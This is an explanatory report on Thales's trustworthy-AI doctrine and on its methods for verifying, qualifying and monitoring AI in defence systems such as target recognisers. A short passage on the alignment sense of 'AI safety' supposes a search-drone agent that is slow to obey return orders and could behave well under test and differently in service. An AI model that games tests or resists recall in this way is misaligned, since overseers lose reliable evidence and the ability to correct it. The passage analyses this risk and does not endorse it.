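# Thales's trustworthy-AI doctrine for defence systems and its cortAIx unit

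## What does Thales build, and why is AI hard to trust in it?

Thales is a French company that makes radars, sonars, missiles, satellites, cockpit electronics and cybersecurity products. It employs 85,000 people, operates in 65 countries and had sales of €22.1 billion in 2025, 55% from defence and 45% from civil business, according to its *2025 CSR Integrated Report* (2026). The large orders listed with its annual results include 5,000 air-defence missiles for the British defence ministry, sonars for the next French ballistic-missile submarines, a lunar lander for the European Space Agency, and in-flight entertainment for a US airline's Boeing 777s (Thales, 2026). Defence is growing fastest, with like-for-like growth of 13% over the first nine months of 2026, compared with 8.1% for the whole company, according to Loève (2026) in *Thales-Ventes en hausse de 8% sur les trois premiers trimestres*.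 The French state owns 26.60% of the shares and holds 36.35% of the votes, while Dassault Aviation, which builds the Rafale fighter, owns almost as many shares and holds 29.91% of the votes, according to end-2025 figures on Thales' *Investor Relations* page. Thales says the two choose the chairman and chief executive together under a shareholder agreement. The state also buys from Thales through its defence procurement agency, the DGA.

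Thales has more than 800 AI specialists. Since 2019 it has used the label "TrUE AI" (transparent, understandable, ethical) for how it wants them to work, and in 2024 it grouped their work in a unit called cortAIx. The label is meant to address a problem that comes from the products themselves.

### Critical systems and their constraints

A Thales position paper on AI for critical systems defines them as systems whose failure can cause death, severe injury, substantial material damage or environmental harm. They include aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices, bank payment systems and defence equipment. In her slides *IA de confiance* (2021), Thales AI expert Juliette Mattioli separates safety-critical systems, whose failure may injure or kill someone, from mission-critical ones, whose failure may make a larger activity fail. A frigate's radar is mission-critical on a routine patrol and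 becomes safety-critical when a missile is approaching. Time to respond can be very short in such cases. At a press briefing in Singapore, Thales's chief scientist, Marko Erman, gave the example of telling friend from foe with "one millisecond to react" (Computer Weekly, *Thales*).

This kind of equipment also operates in conditions that make AI harder to use. The position paper lists limits on size, weight and electrical power, since the computer has to fit inside the drone, vehicle or sensor. Links between subsystems may drop out, carry little data or face enemy jamming, so a drone over a front line often cannot send a hard question to a data centre and wait for the answer, as a phone assistant can. Defence data for training AI is also often scarce or too sensitive to share.

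Thales says a radar can produce terabytes of data in an hour and an electronic-warfare system petabytes, but annotated examples are scarce. An annotated example might be a recording with a reliable note of which aircraft produced which echo. An army is unlikely to have many of these for an opponent's newest equipment.

Because of these limits, Thales designs cameras that choose among several algorithms according to the available computing power, and that send back a short text, a still image or high-definition video according to the bandwidth. Thales uses the word "polymorphic" for functions like these, which give up some performance when resources run short. A buyer therefore needs to know how well the camera recognises a vehicle in each configuration, including the one that runs when the link is down.

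### Machine learning, symbolic AI and hybrid AI

Engineers have two quite different ways to build a function that recognises things or makes decisions. In symbolic AI, experts write down knowledge as rules, logic or structured descriptions of a field, and the program derives consequences from it. For example, a maintenance program might flag an engine when its vibration and temperature both pass set limits, and anyone who doubts a warning can read the rule behind it. Authorities have already accepted simple systems like this under existing standards.

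In machine learning, engineers collect examples instead of writing rules, then run a procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the examples well enough. Deep learning and the large language models behind chatbots are both types of machine learning. Thales calls the whole family "connectionist" AI. It suits perception, where rules are impractical to write, but the company concedes that it often lacks transparency and robustness and uses a lot of data and energy. Symbolic AI handles uncertainty poorly.

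A learned model can also learn a misleading correlation. Erman's example was that shark bites rise with ice-cream sales, because more people swim and buy ice cream in hot weather. A model given only those two sets of figures cannot discover that the weather explains both.

Thales's preferred remedy is hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with existing knowledge, such as rules, maps of concepts or physical equations. A physics-informed neural network, for instance, learns from examples, while known equations, such as those for electromagnetic waves, restrict its answers. Erman told reporters that the hybrid approach identifies causes as well as correlations, and so lets the company prove scientifically that a system is reliable.

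That strong claim holds better in some cases than in others. An equation can rule out answers that violate it, but it can't distinguish a tank from a lorry under the same trees, because both obey physics. Thales also uses "hybrid" broadly. Its position paper includes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and language models with a document search attached. So when the company reports hybrid AI in more than 100 products, readers can't tell from that figure how many contain a component whose behaviour could be derived from rules.

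### Why a vehicle in a picture resists a written requirement

Rafale fighters carry TALIOS, a Thales laser targeting pod, and the company uses AI to detect targets with it. Thomas Delavallade, an AI specialist at Thales, says in the company's web article *Trustworthy AI*, "We simply cannot afford to not trust the system."

An engineer designing a safety valve writes a requirement that the valve shall open when the pressure exceeds 8 bar. A programmer writes a few lines of code to do it, and a tester checks the valve at pressures just below 8 bar, at 8 and just above. Each line of code traces back to the requirement, and a reviewer can read the code and confirm that nothing else affects the result.

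If a system is required to mark every tank in an image, no one knows how to write that requirement as a list of conditions on pixels that picks out tanks and only tanks. A tank may stand side-on or half behind a wall, in snow or at dusk, and a one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers. According to the position paper, one of the main obstacles to AI in critical systems is that engineers do not know how to define the domain of application when the input is vision or natural language.

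So they collect labelled pictures and train a model on them. The pictures largely replace the written requirement, and a gap in the pictures becomes a gap in the requirement that no reviewer can find by reading. Reading the code does not help either, because it consists of ordinary arithmetic on learned numbers and can be free of programming errors even when the system labels a bus as a tank.

Finally, the engineers test the system on pictures they kept out of its training and state the result as a percentage, which holds for conditions that resemble those pictures. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026) gives an example of how quickly conditions can change. An enemy covers its tanks with vegetation overnight, and the next day the system misses more of them, although no part has broken and the software is the same. Craters, debris and dust that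 changes the colour of buildings and plants alter the battlefield in a similar way.

More testing helps only up to a point, because critical systems have to fail so rarely. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study with practising engineers, one participant who works on driver-assistance systems aims for 10<sup>-8</sup> failures an hour, or one in 100 million hours. If failures come at random and at a constant rate, a team would need about 300 million hours of driving without a failure to support that target with 95% confidence. That is a thousand cars driving day and night for 34 years. Engineers reach such figures by combining tests with other evidence: disciplined processes, staged checks, an analysis of everything that could go wrong, and a design that people can inspect. People cannot inspect a learned component the way they inspect a conventional design,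 though designers can surround it with simpler parts that they can.

People outside Thales see the same gap. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, points out that the two established car-safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, do not fully cover properties such as robustness and transparency in AI, and that the newer ISO/PAS 8800 only begins to. Aviation has been more cautious. In *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, Thales researcher Fateh Kaakai notes that the flight controls of commercial aircraft contain no AI, and that the European aviation regulator does not currently envisage allowing it in the most critical functions.

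### The vocabulary of checking

Four terms from the older method recur wherever Thales writes about AI, and the tank fits all of them a little awkwardly.

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. For the recogniser, engineers verify that it finds the required share of tanks in the conditions they described in advance. Validation means checking that those requirements are correct and complete for the intended use. A recogniser can pass verification and still fail its crew when the enemy covers tanks with branches, if the described conditions did not include branches. That is a failure of validation, and better test scores on the old pictures would not have exposed it.

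Robustness means that a system keeps its required performance when its inputs are disturbed, unusual or hostile. Thales' *Trustworthy AI* (2026), a June paper with the same title as the web article, quotes an international standard according to which a robust system keeps its level of performance "under all circumstances". No vision system does that, so in practice a claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies the disturbance and its range, such as the amount of blur or fog or the number of missing pixels.

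Certification is formal acceptance by a regulator, such as an aviation authority. Formal acceptance by the customer, such as a defence ministry, is usually called qualification. In both cases, someone outside the design team has to review the evidence and decide whether to accept the system. Mattioli puts the burden of proof on the maker: "simply saying that it works is not enough."

### Safety, security and the two senses of "AI safety"

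Engineers distinguish safety from security. Safety covers malfunctions and unintended harm caused by the system itself or the conditions it meets, while security covers attacks. The June paper makes roughly this distinction, but Thales acknowledges in its engineering paper that the two overlap where AI is involved, because either a malicious act or unexpected natural conditions can change the input in a way that leads to a wrong output.

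Camouflage falls between natural variation and deliberate attack. An enemy put the branches there, but the resulting picture may differ little from one of a tank parked in a hedge, and the crew misses the tank either way. Unlike fog, however, an opponent can adapt to the recogniser, and one who discovers which arrangement of branches works will use it on every tank. A failure rate measured on natural variation is therefore a poor guide to performance against someone trying to cause failures.

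The phrase "AI safety" has two senses, and understanding the rest of the subject requires distinguishing them. In the engineering sense, which covers everything up to this point, an AI component is safe when it performs as specified and causes no accidents. Many researchers who study advanced AI use the phrase in the alignment sense, which concerns misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims that differ from what its developers or users intend) and loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop such a system).

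The worry mainly concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions themselves, such as running software or sending commands. The tank recogniser is not an agent, because it only takes in an image and returns labels. The engineering sense covers most of what can go wrong inside it, but not what people do with the labels.

A system that directs a group of search drones for several hours comes closer. Suppose engineers train one to cover as much ground as possible, and it covers more when it is slow to obey an order to return. The engineers can require the drones to return at once and test that they do, which is probably the right answer for a system of modest ability. Alignment researchers object that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a test, obey during it and behave differently in service. A passed test would then be much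 weaker evidence than it is for a valve. The engineering method depends on a system behaving in service as it did under test, provided that the conditions are the same. With the camouflaged tank, the conditions differ, but a misaligned agent could fail in service even if they were the same.

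## What do "transparent, understandable and ethical" mean in Thales's documents?

Thales introduced "TrUE AI", short for transparent, understandable and ethical AI, at the Paris Air Show in June 2019. Thales (2019) briefly defined each word in its launch release. With transparent AI, "users can see the data used to arrive at a conclusion". Understandable AI can explain and justify its results. Ethical AI follows standards, protocols, laws and human rights.

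Erman, then chief technology officer, said the company needed a framework to put AI in context and calm fears fed by the "Terminator" films, according to AIN's *AI Is Opportunity Not Threat, Says Thales* (2019). He gave the example of an AI assistant that tells a pilot to turn left when the pilot would rather go straight on. A pilot who does not know the reasons for the advice has no good grounds for following or ignoring it. Erman did not regard AI as a threat to humanity, because a machine is "unable to develop its own plan", though he accepted that it could malfunction or be misused. So the three words concern people who have to rely on a machine's output, not an agent that hides its aims during a test.

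That month Thales also bought Psibernetix, a small US company whose ALPHA program had, according to the launch release, consistently beaten top pilots in simulated air combat. ALPHA uses decision trees and fuzzy logic, whose rules use degrees ("fairly close") instead of yes or no. Engineers can read these rules, so ALPHA fits the word "understandable" better than a deep neural network would.

Thales used "ethical" in a narrow sense from the start. David Sadek, then its director of AI research, told reporters at the show that it was "not up to Thales to decide what is or is not ethical", according to Breaking Defense's *Ethics At Heart Of Thales' AI Strategy*. He said Thales's job was to develop technology that lets customers apply ethical principles. By that account, the company follows rules made by others and leaves other ethical decisions to its customers.

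### The Digital Ethics Charter

In 2022 Thales added a Digital Ethics Charter, which contains ten commitments and applies to every employee. Four concern human control of AI, explainable systems, privacy, and security. Three concern climate change, frugal use of data, and eco-design, and the last three cover discriminatory bias, digital inclusion, and staff training. The Charter does not use the TrUE AI label.

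Thales has since rewritten the two commitments most relevant here, but its website still shows the older wording. The newer edition, Thales' *Digital Ethics Charter* (2026), is dated October 2025 on its back page.

In the 2022 wording of the first commitment, Thales promised that people would keep the ability to take control of AI systems, within the uses agreed with the customer. It added that it used AI to help people make decisions, "not to replace human beings". The newer edition omits that sentence. In it, Thales guarantees the ability to control its AI systems in operation and throughout their life cycle. For systems that leave no time for a person to step in, it also now promises a risk analysis beforehand to set the system's area of action.

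Thales replaced "explainable" with "transparent" in the second commitment. It used to promise to explain the rules by which its algorithms operate and give details of their design. It now promises to state the type of AI in a system and how the AI functions interact with other components and with people. Both versions make an exception for confidential data. A customer could ask for more about the algorithm itself under the old text, because knowing that a camera contains a neural network explains very little about how it picks out a tank. But the new text covers the links between the AI and the rest of the system, where accidents also start.

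### When "Reliable" joined the name

In October 2021, Mattioli's slides headed "Thales TrUE AI Strategy" already listed four requirements: validity, explainability, security and responsibility. Explainability matches "understandable", and responsibility, which she defined as compliance with ethical, legal and regulatory frameworks, matches "ethical". Validity and security have no counterpart among the three words. In the position paper dated November 2024, Thales called the same four "essential prerequisites" for the qualification, approval and certification of critical AI-based systems.

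Thales had added a fourth word, "Reliable", to the name by January 2025. In a footnote to a press release issued before France's AI summit, it expanded "TRuE AI", now with a capital R, as Transparent, Reliable, Understandable, Ethical. A copy on the EuropaWire news service is dated 22 January (Thales, 2025).

The three-word version reappeared in January 2026 in an engineering paper, where Thales traces the approach to 2019 and expands it as transparent, understandable and ethical. A footnote in the same paper uses the spelling with the capital R and gives the four words as valid, explainable, robust and responsible. In June 2026, Kalina Genet, Edouard Roger and Clément Engel of Thales wrote "TRUE AI" with all four words. They cite the French edition of the January paper for the expansion, although the English edition has three words. According to the web article that accompanies their paper,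 Thales introduced the four-word version "as early as 2019", but this does not match the release from that year.

"Reliable" did not add a new requirement, because Mattioli's slides already included validity as a requirement, and the June paper lists reliability under validity. The change in "transparent" is larger. In January 2026 it still meant that users see the relevant data behind a conclusion. In June 2026 the summary under the same word reads "Clear design and deployment guidelines, respect for confidentiality and consent". Neither wording requires what the other does, so a system could meet the June one without showing its operator any data.

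| Date | Who | What they defined |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Thales, launch release | Transparent (users see the data behind a conclusion), understandable (explains and justifies results), ethical (follows standards, laws and human rights) |
| October 2021 | Mattioli, slides | Validity, explainability, security, responsibility |
| 2022 | Thales, Digital Ethics Charter | Ten commitments, beginning with human control and explainable systems |
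| November 2024 | Thales, position paper | Mattioli's four requirements as prerequisites for certification |
| January 2025 | Thales, press release | Transparent, reliable, understandable, ethical, resting on the same four requirements |
| October 2025 | Thales, new edition of the Charter | Second commitment changes from "explainable" to "transparent" |
| January 2026 | Thales, engineering paper | The three words of 2019 |
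| June 2026 | Thales, paper by Genet, Roger and Engel | Four words, and four pillars with 23 principles under them |

### Validity and the other three pillars

Genet and her co-authors present trustworthy AI as a temple with four pillars. They call validity the foremost principle for any use of AI. A valid system does everything it is supposed to do and nothing else. The developer has to confirm this with objective evidence for a specific intended use.

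In a landscape with 100 tanks, a recogniser might mark 99 objects, of which 92 are tanks and seven are buses. It does what it is supposed to do, since it marks tanks, but it does not do all of it, because it misses eight, and the seven buses break the "nothing else" clause. Its recall, the share of tanks it finds, is 92%, and its precision, the share of its marks that are correct, is 93%. Engineers can raise recall by lowering the confidence the system needs to mark an object, but it might then mark 97 tanks and 40 buses, which would reduce precision to 71%. A safety valve can meet all three clauses exactly, but a learned recogniser has to trade finding every tank against marking nothing else, so "valid" means little for such a system until someone states both figures and the conditions in which they hold.

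"Nothing else" also rules out functions that nobody asked for, such as a camera that keeps recordings it should delete. Showing that a system has no such functions is harder than showing that it has a low miss rate, because a tester would have to look for behaviour that no requirement mentions.

The June paper places 23 principles under the pillars.

| Pillar | Principles under it | Outside sources cited |
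|---|---|---|
| Validity and safety | General safety plan, reliability, quality and integrity, proportionality and "do no harm", fairness and non-discrimination | European Commission, ISO, UNESCO |
| Security | Robustness, resilience, cybersecurity, auditability, privacy, human oversight | European Commission, ISO, CNIL |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency, interpretability, traceability, accountability | OECD, ISO, IBM, IEEE |
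| Responsibility | Human-centric AI, fundamental rights, responsibility of actors, regulatory compliance, sustainable development, human well-being, frugality, intellectual property | European Commission, OECD, UNESCO, IEEE, EU AI Act, IBM, AFNOR, WIPO, CNIL |

The paper classifies human oversight and robustness under security, a pillar whose stated purpose is protection against "cyberattacks and external threats". But oversight is mostly needed when the system makes a mistake without being attacked, and robustness also covers conditions such as fog. By the paper's own wording, safety addresses "inherent issues and unintended consequences" and security means "protecting AI systems from external threats", so much of human oversight belongs under safety. The classification does not change the requirement, but it could affect which project team is responsible for it.

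Placing bias under validity makes more sense. If an automated passport gate wrongly rejects one ethnic group three times as often as another, it is failing at its job for the first group, and engineers can measure the failure by counting errors for each group. But this approach catches only bias that shows up as error. Engineers could not tell from accuracy figures that a face-recognition camera, though equally accurate for everyone, was pointed at one neighbourhood.

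### What Thales borrowed and what it added

According to the paper, its principles come from an analysis of existing frameworks and Thales's own research. Each of the 23 principles has an outside source in brackets. For 17 of them, the source is at least one of four bodies: the European Commission (whose expert group published guidelines on trustworthy AI in 2019), the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and the standards body ISO. The sources for the other six are the French data-protection authority CNIL, the engineers' association IEEE, the French standards body AFNOR, the UN's intellectual-property agency WIPO, and web pages by IBM. Much of the text is direct quotation.

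Because Thales's list is borrowed, a buyer can compare it with another supplier's and read the original texts. But the originals were mostly written with civilian uses in mind. Under the safety plan, a system does what it should "without harming living beings or the environment". A maker of air-defence missiles can apply that to the soldiers who handle the missile, but hardly to the crew of the aircraft it hits. The June paper uses UNESCO's meaning of "proportionality", which is that the use of AI must go no further than a legitimate aim requires. In the law of armed conflict, the same word forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A weapon could satisfy one meaning and violate the other. The paper does describe its subject as digital services with AI components, but the web article applies the four pillars to the company's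 work in general and uses target detection with the TALIOS pod as its main defence example.

Thales's own additions are fewer. The three-part definition of validity has no outside citation and was already in Mattioli's slides. Another addition is sovereignty. The paper says that trustworthy AI at Thales also meets strict sovereignty requirements for strategic sectors. The word usually means that a state can run a system and keep control of its data without depending on a foreign supplier. Sovereignty matters a great deal to a defence ministry, but it is not one of the 23 principles, so the paper gives no definition to check a product against.

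Frugality does have an entry, which defines it as reducing the materials and energy a system needs, from the design stage, if necessary by requiring less of it. The definition comes from AFNOR's 2024 specification on frugal AI, which Thales is helping to draft, according to the web article. Erman had already named sustainability as a core consideration in 2019, and frugality is also useful for equipment that must run on a drone's battery. It may not make a system more trustworthy, because a smaller model may be easier to test but may also detect fewer tanks.

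### What would show that a system fails?

Computer Weekly quoted Erman as saying of trust, "It's not the words – you'd have to prove trust". In the engineering paper, Mattioli and her co-authors write that trustworthiness "does not have units" and so, strictly speaking, may not be measurable. They say engineers have to score separate attributes and then combine them in a way that suits the application. It is therefore more useful to take each word separately and ask what observation would count against calling a system transparent, understandable or ethical.

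"Reliable" is the easiest of these terms to test. ISO defines it as consistent intended behaviour and results. A tank recogniser is unreliable if it misses more tanks than its makers declared for the given conditions, or if it gives different answers to the same image when they said it would not. To check this, the customer needs only the declared figures and enough new images.

A tester could check "transparent" by picking a hundred entries from a system's log and asking the operator to call up the data behind each one. The result depends on which data the definition means. Nearly any system with a screen would pass if it means the image the system analysed, but if it means the training images, operators will seldom be able to see them, and in defence they may be secret. Delavallade takes the stronger view for investigations. He says in the web article that when something goes wrong, the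 company needs to know how the model reached its decision and which training data it relied on. A product would fail his version if nobody at Thales knew which data had trained the copy of the model on the aircraft that day. An outsider could run that test only if the contract gave access to the records.

"Understandable" is harder, because a false explanation can be easy to understand. In its 2024 position paper, Thales gives the example of ChatGPT, which was asked soon after its launch whether an elephant egg or a whale egg is heavier. Neither animal lays eggs, but ChatGPT chose the elephant egg and gave a well-built explanation that, Thales notes, a child would find perfectly logical. Thales calls such a system persuasive rather than explainable. An explainable system must communicate relevant elements that experts or users can comprehend.

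The distinction is good, but Thales's criterion is too weak to enforce it. The egg explanation was comprehensible but false, and an explanation can also mislead by giving true facts that played no part in the result. Suppose the recogniser marks a tank and highlights the gun barrel as its reason. An engineer can blank out the barrel and run the image again. If the system's confidence stays the same, the barrel was not the reason, however sensible it looked to the crew. Repeating this over several hundred images would give a failure rate for the explanations, separate from the failure rate for the labels. Erman's pilot needs the first figure as much as the second, because a convincing but wrong reason for turning left is worse than no reason.

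The June paper sets a much stricter requirement under accountability, which it distinguishes from responsibility (identifying who is liable). It quotes IEEE's demand for "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". A rule-based maintenance program can supply that, but a deep network that labels images currently cannot. Read literally, the requirement would exclude the kind of AI that Thales uses for perception, unless the rationale may come from the parts of the system around the network.

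A system is not "ethical" if it breaches a standard, law or right that someone can name. Many of these apply to a passport gate in the EU. Fewer apply to a purely military system, partly because the EU's AI Act does not cover it, and where none applies, a definition based on rules cannot be used to judge the system. The Charter also helps little, because its only commitment with both a figure and a deadline is that eco-design would cover all new products by 2023.

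Thales has started to turn some of the commitments into checks. In late 2024 it set up a governance structure to oversee the assessment of all its AI products against responsible-AI criteria, Mattioli said in Thales's *Responsible AI in action*. A pilot planned for 2025 was to apply six of the ten commitments to a first set of products at cortAIx Factory, the part of cortAIx that turns AI projects into industrial ones. The six were human control, transparency, privacy, security, frugal use of data, and bias. She said the company also planned a system of specific checks.

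## How does Thales turn the principles into engineering steps?

The product checks that Mattioli described begin with the Charter's commitments, but engineers who build a radar or a targeting pod also need a procedure to follow. Thales set one out in the January 2026 engineering paper that Mattioli wrote with Kaakai and four colleagues. The procedure begins with the conditions in which a product will work and continues into monitoring after delivery. The paper does not apply the procedure to a real product, so it gives no results to judge it by.

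Much of the method came from joint research. From 2018 Thales contributed to DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French and Quebec project on AI for critical systems, and in 2021 it helped found Confiance.ai, a French state-funded programme that ran until 2024. The European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains that programme's methods and tools, and the CSIA research programme is extending them to hybrid and generative AI, according to Thales.

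### From operating conditions to a requirement

Engineers first decide which functions of a system may use AI, weighing safety against operational benefit. Kaakai calls this choice "a first layer of safety" in an article on Thales's website. He considers AI suitable for object detection and decision support, but not for an airliner's flight controls.

They then describe every foreseeable condition in which the whole system will operate. Thales asks them to pay particular attention to rare events and to combinations or sequences of conditions that could be dangerous. The company says this step "shakes up the habits" of AI researchers and engineers.

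The subset of these conditions that the AI component has to handle is its operational design domain. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe this domain with three groups of parameters: the environment (weather, brightness, blur), the operation (altitude, speed, angles) and the health of the system (whether the component must still work after a sensor fails).

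Their example is a learned component that an aircraft uses during take-off. Its domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too few recordings of take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero and above and use other parts of the component for lower altitudes. However, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Either the designers excluded them deliberately or they forgot them, in which case they may not discover the mistake until the component is in service.

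Thales has engineers refine the domain downwards from the system's requirements and upwards from the data they hold. If the requirements include snow and the pictures contain none, the engineers can see the gap before training. But they can only find gaps this way in conditions that somebody listed. Kaakai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no aviation standard yet contained a rigorous process for developing and validating such a domain.

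Hazard analysis then identifies the harm that a mistake by the component could cause. Thales says this can set the algorithm's performance requirement, as a cap on the worst error that engineers consider credible. The cap depends on the operating conditions. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a DEEL white paper whose contributors include engineers from Thales and the DGA, shows this with a pedestrian detector. A detector that fails once in 1,000 encounters will fail about once every 17 hours in a city where it meets one obstacle a minute, but once every 1,000 hours on a country road where it meets one an hour.

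### The two V's of the W

Engineers have traditionally drawn the development of a system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements through specification to design, build the product at the bottom, and work up the right side through integration, verification and validation. Thales puts another V in front for the learned algorithm, making a W. According to the engineering paper, the W comes from guidance the European aviation regulator issued in 2021, but Thales's web article presents it as a new cycle the company is developing.

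In the algorithm V, engineers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the algorithm and complete the operational design domain. They collect and clean data, sometimes adding synthetic images, and check it against written quality requirements, including whether the synthetic images are close enough to real ones. They train a model, evaluate it, change it and train it again. They may also shrink it to fit a small computer, for example by removing parts that contribute little or storing its numbers with fewer digits.

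Training minimises a score called the loss function, which usually treats all mistakes alike. Delseny and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian can kill someone, while detecting one who is not there causes needless braking. Engineers learn from the hazard analysis which error is worse, but this affects the model only if they build it into the loss function or the confidence threshold. Thales does not explain in the paper how to do that.

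In the implementation V, engineers build the finished algorithm into the software and chips that will go into the vehicle or aircraft. Thales makes its own neural processor for such uses. This step can introduce new failures. For example, a recogniser might take 20 milliseconds to process an image on a computing cluster but 200 on a drone's processor, by which time the camera's view has changed.

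| | Algorithm V | Implementation V |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work takes place | A private computing cluster or a secured part of a cloud | The hardware that will carry the algorithm in service |
| What engineers check | Whether requirements are correct and complete; performance in simulation, in chosen scenarios and at the edges of the domain; how the model reaches its results; whether the tests cover the domain | The same test data again, plus longest running time, delay, memory and power use |
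| Evidence at the end | The algorithm meets its requirements in the learning environment | Moving it to the real hardware has not degraded it |
| What could still be wrong | The domain may omit a condition that occurs in service | The same, because the tests rest on the same domain |

Mattioli says the evidence has to serve the user, the designer who debugs the system and the auditor who certifies it. The W mostly produces evidence for the designer and the auditor. A user such as a pilot needs something usable in seconds, which a report on how well the tests cover the domain does not provide.

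Thales also expects engineers to use AI tools to write requirements, code and tests. When AI writes a set of requirements, Thales advises having a person or a different kind of tool check them, because AI could repeat its own mistakes. It calls for a standard for qualifying AI tools, modelled on the aviation standard for conventional software tools.

### What a test without misses can prove

The algorithm V ends with test results, and simple arithmetic shows how much they can prove. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that engineers want to claim a tank recogniser misses at most one tank in 10,000, and they test it on pictures it has never processed.

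If the true miss rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The engineers want 95% confidence, so they look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for small p.

Showing that a recogniser misses at most one tank in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 pictures without a miss. If it misses one, the engineers need about 47,000. Real recognisers often do far worse, but the same arithmetic applies to any component with a demanding target.

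The formula only works if the tests are independent. Suppose the 30,000 pictures are video frames of 60 tanks filmed from a circling aircraft. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the engineers have closer to 60 independent tests, and with 3/60 they can claim no better than one miss in 20.

The pictures also have to show the described conditions in the right proportions. If 1% of them show dusk, the engineers have 300 pictures of dusk, and no misses on those would support a limit of one miss in 100 at dusk. The overall claim could be correct even if the recogniser did a hundred times worse at dusk.

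In Thales's own example, the enemy covers its tanks with vegetation overnight. If half the tanks have branches on them by morning and the recogniser misses 30% of those, it misses at least 15% of all tanks, which is 1,500 times the limit the engineers claimed. Their arithmetic was correct, but their 30,000 cases came from the conditions they had described. Another million pictures of uncovered tanks would not have helped, because those conditions no longer hold.

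Delseny and colleagues draw the general conclusion that probabilities measured on a dataset cannot serve as safety indicators as they stand. They also tried using a theorem from learning theory that bounds the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation. For a model with a complexity score of 100,000, keeping that difference to about one in 100,000 would take around 10<sup>15</sup> examples. They call the approach correct in theory but intractable in practice, though researchers have proved tighter bounds in some cases. By the rule above, a test with no errors would need 300,000 cases to support a limit of one in 100,000. Both calculations assume that the data represent the conditions of use, so the camouflage invalidates both.

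### Updating a model faster than the process allows

Thales uses the camouflaged tanks to argue for what it calls incremental development and qualification. Engineers would make small, frequent changes to a model, and the authorities would accept each change without restarting qualification. Thales also gives civilian examples, such as delivery drones that come across an unexpected construction site.

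It calls repeating the full W for every update infeasible because of the time and cost. Suppose reconnaissance flights supply 300 independent pictures of camouflaged tanks by the evening. Even if the engineers used all 300 for testing and none for training, a test with no misses would support only a claim of at most one miss in 100. A claim of one in 10,000 would need 30,000 pictures, and the enemy might have changed the camouflage again by the time they were collected.

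Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because it can change any of the network's internal numbers. A retrained network might detect tanks under branches but start missing uncovered ones at dusk. Engineers can catch some of these failures by rerunning the stored tests, which is quick once they have automated them. Testing the new conditions takes more work because it requires new data.

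Thales wants companies and the authorities that approve and certify systems to jointly research new methods for formalising the trade-offs between "a sufficient level of safety and security" and strategic mission objectives. Engineers would assess the risk that each trade-off creates and report it to the appropriate authorities, such as military command.

Customers and regulators normally expect a product to reach an agreed standard of evidence before it enters service. Thales's proposal would treat the urgency of the mission as a reason to accept less evidence, provided that someone with authority knows how much less.

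There is a good argument for that. The commander's alternative is the old model, which has plenty of evidence behind it, but only for conditions that ended yesterday. If it now misses 30% of camouflaged tanks, a new model with little evidence could easily be safer for the crews who depend on it.

The two kinds of error hurt different people. A missed tank endangers the commander's own forces. A model trained on vehicles under branches might also start marking farm trailers parked under trees, which endangers anyone nearby. A commander has strong reasons to care about misses and may learn about false marks only later. A sound method would set a separate limit on false marks that mission needs could not override, but Thales does not say whether its method would. So far it has offered a research priority, without thresholds or an example of a report to a commander.

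Thales also has a commercial interest in faster acceptance. In the same paper, it calls the move from fixed AI products to AI services, with continuous monitoring and retraining, "a strategic industrial necessity". Customers probably need the updates, but a company that sells them is not the best judge of how much evidence an update requires.

### Monitoring a system in service

Thales expects runtime assurance to cover what checks before delivery cannot, and to matter more as systems become more autonomous. For the tank recogniser, it might work like this.

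1. A monitor compares each image with the operational design domain. It checks whether brightness, blur, altitude and distance are within the described ranges.
2. A second check tests conditions that should always hold. If the system marks a tank, for example, the computer can estimate the object's length from its distance and its size in the image. A "tank" 25 metres long fails the check.
3. If either check fails, the system follows a recovery strategy. It may alert the crew, switch to a backup or reduce what it does. The crew might get the plain image and search it by eye.

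Delseny and colleagues describe a version for control systems. A decision block monitors a learned controller and switches to a simpler one if it detects an error. The simpler controller performs less well, but engineers have much stronger assurance about it.

This protects well against conditions that the designers listed. If the domain excludes fog and fog rolls in, the monitor can detect the loss of contrast and warn the crew. The camouflaged tank is harder to guard against. It stands four kilometres away on a clear day at noon, so every parameter the monitor checks is normal.

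Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that falls inside the domain as the designers described it, but would have fallen outside if they had included one more parameter. In their take-off example, the designers list speed and altitude but leave out air temperature. On a hot day, the model receives values that look ordinary but are wrong for the circumstances. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in operation may not detect novelty, because designers who knew what to measure would already have put it in the domain.

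They see a partial solution. Even if a monitor can't detect the unusual input, it may detect an output outside the plausible range. This would help with a flight-control value but not with a missed tank, because the recogniser produces no mark for the length check to measure.

Thales presents runtime assurance as a safeguard for "unexpected scenarios", but a footnote in the same paper defines an anomaly as something outside the operational design domain. By that definition, a monitor detects departures from conditions the designers thought of, so it may miss a new kind of camouflage that an enemy invents to exploit a condition they didn't consider.

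Some monitors work without a list of parameters. They compare incoming images statistically with the training images, or look for patterns of activity inside the network that did not occur in training. Such a monitor might flag the camouflaged tank. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that these techniques were still research topics and that their reliability was not guaranteed. The monitors can also raise false alarms. At 25 images a second, one that wrongly flags 1% of normal images will interrupt the crew every four seconds on average. Engineers can make it less sensitive, but then it will miss more unusual images.

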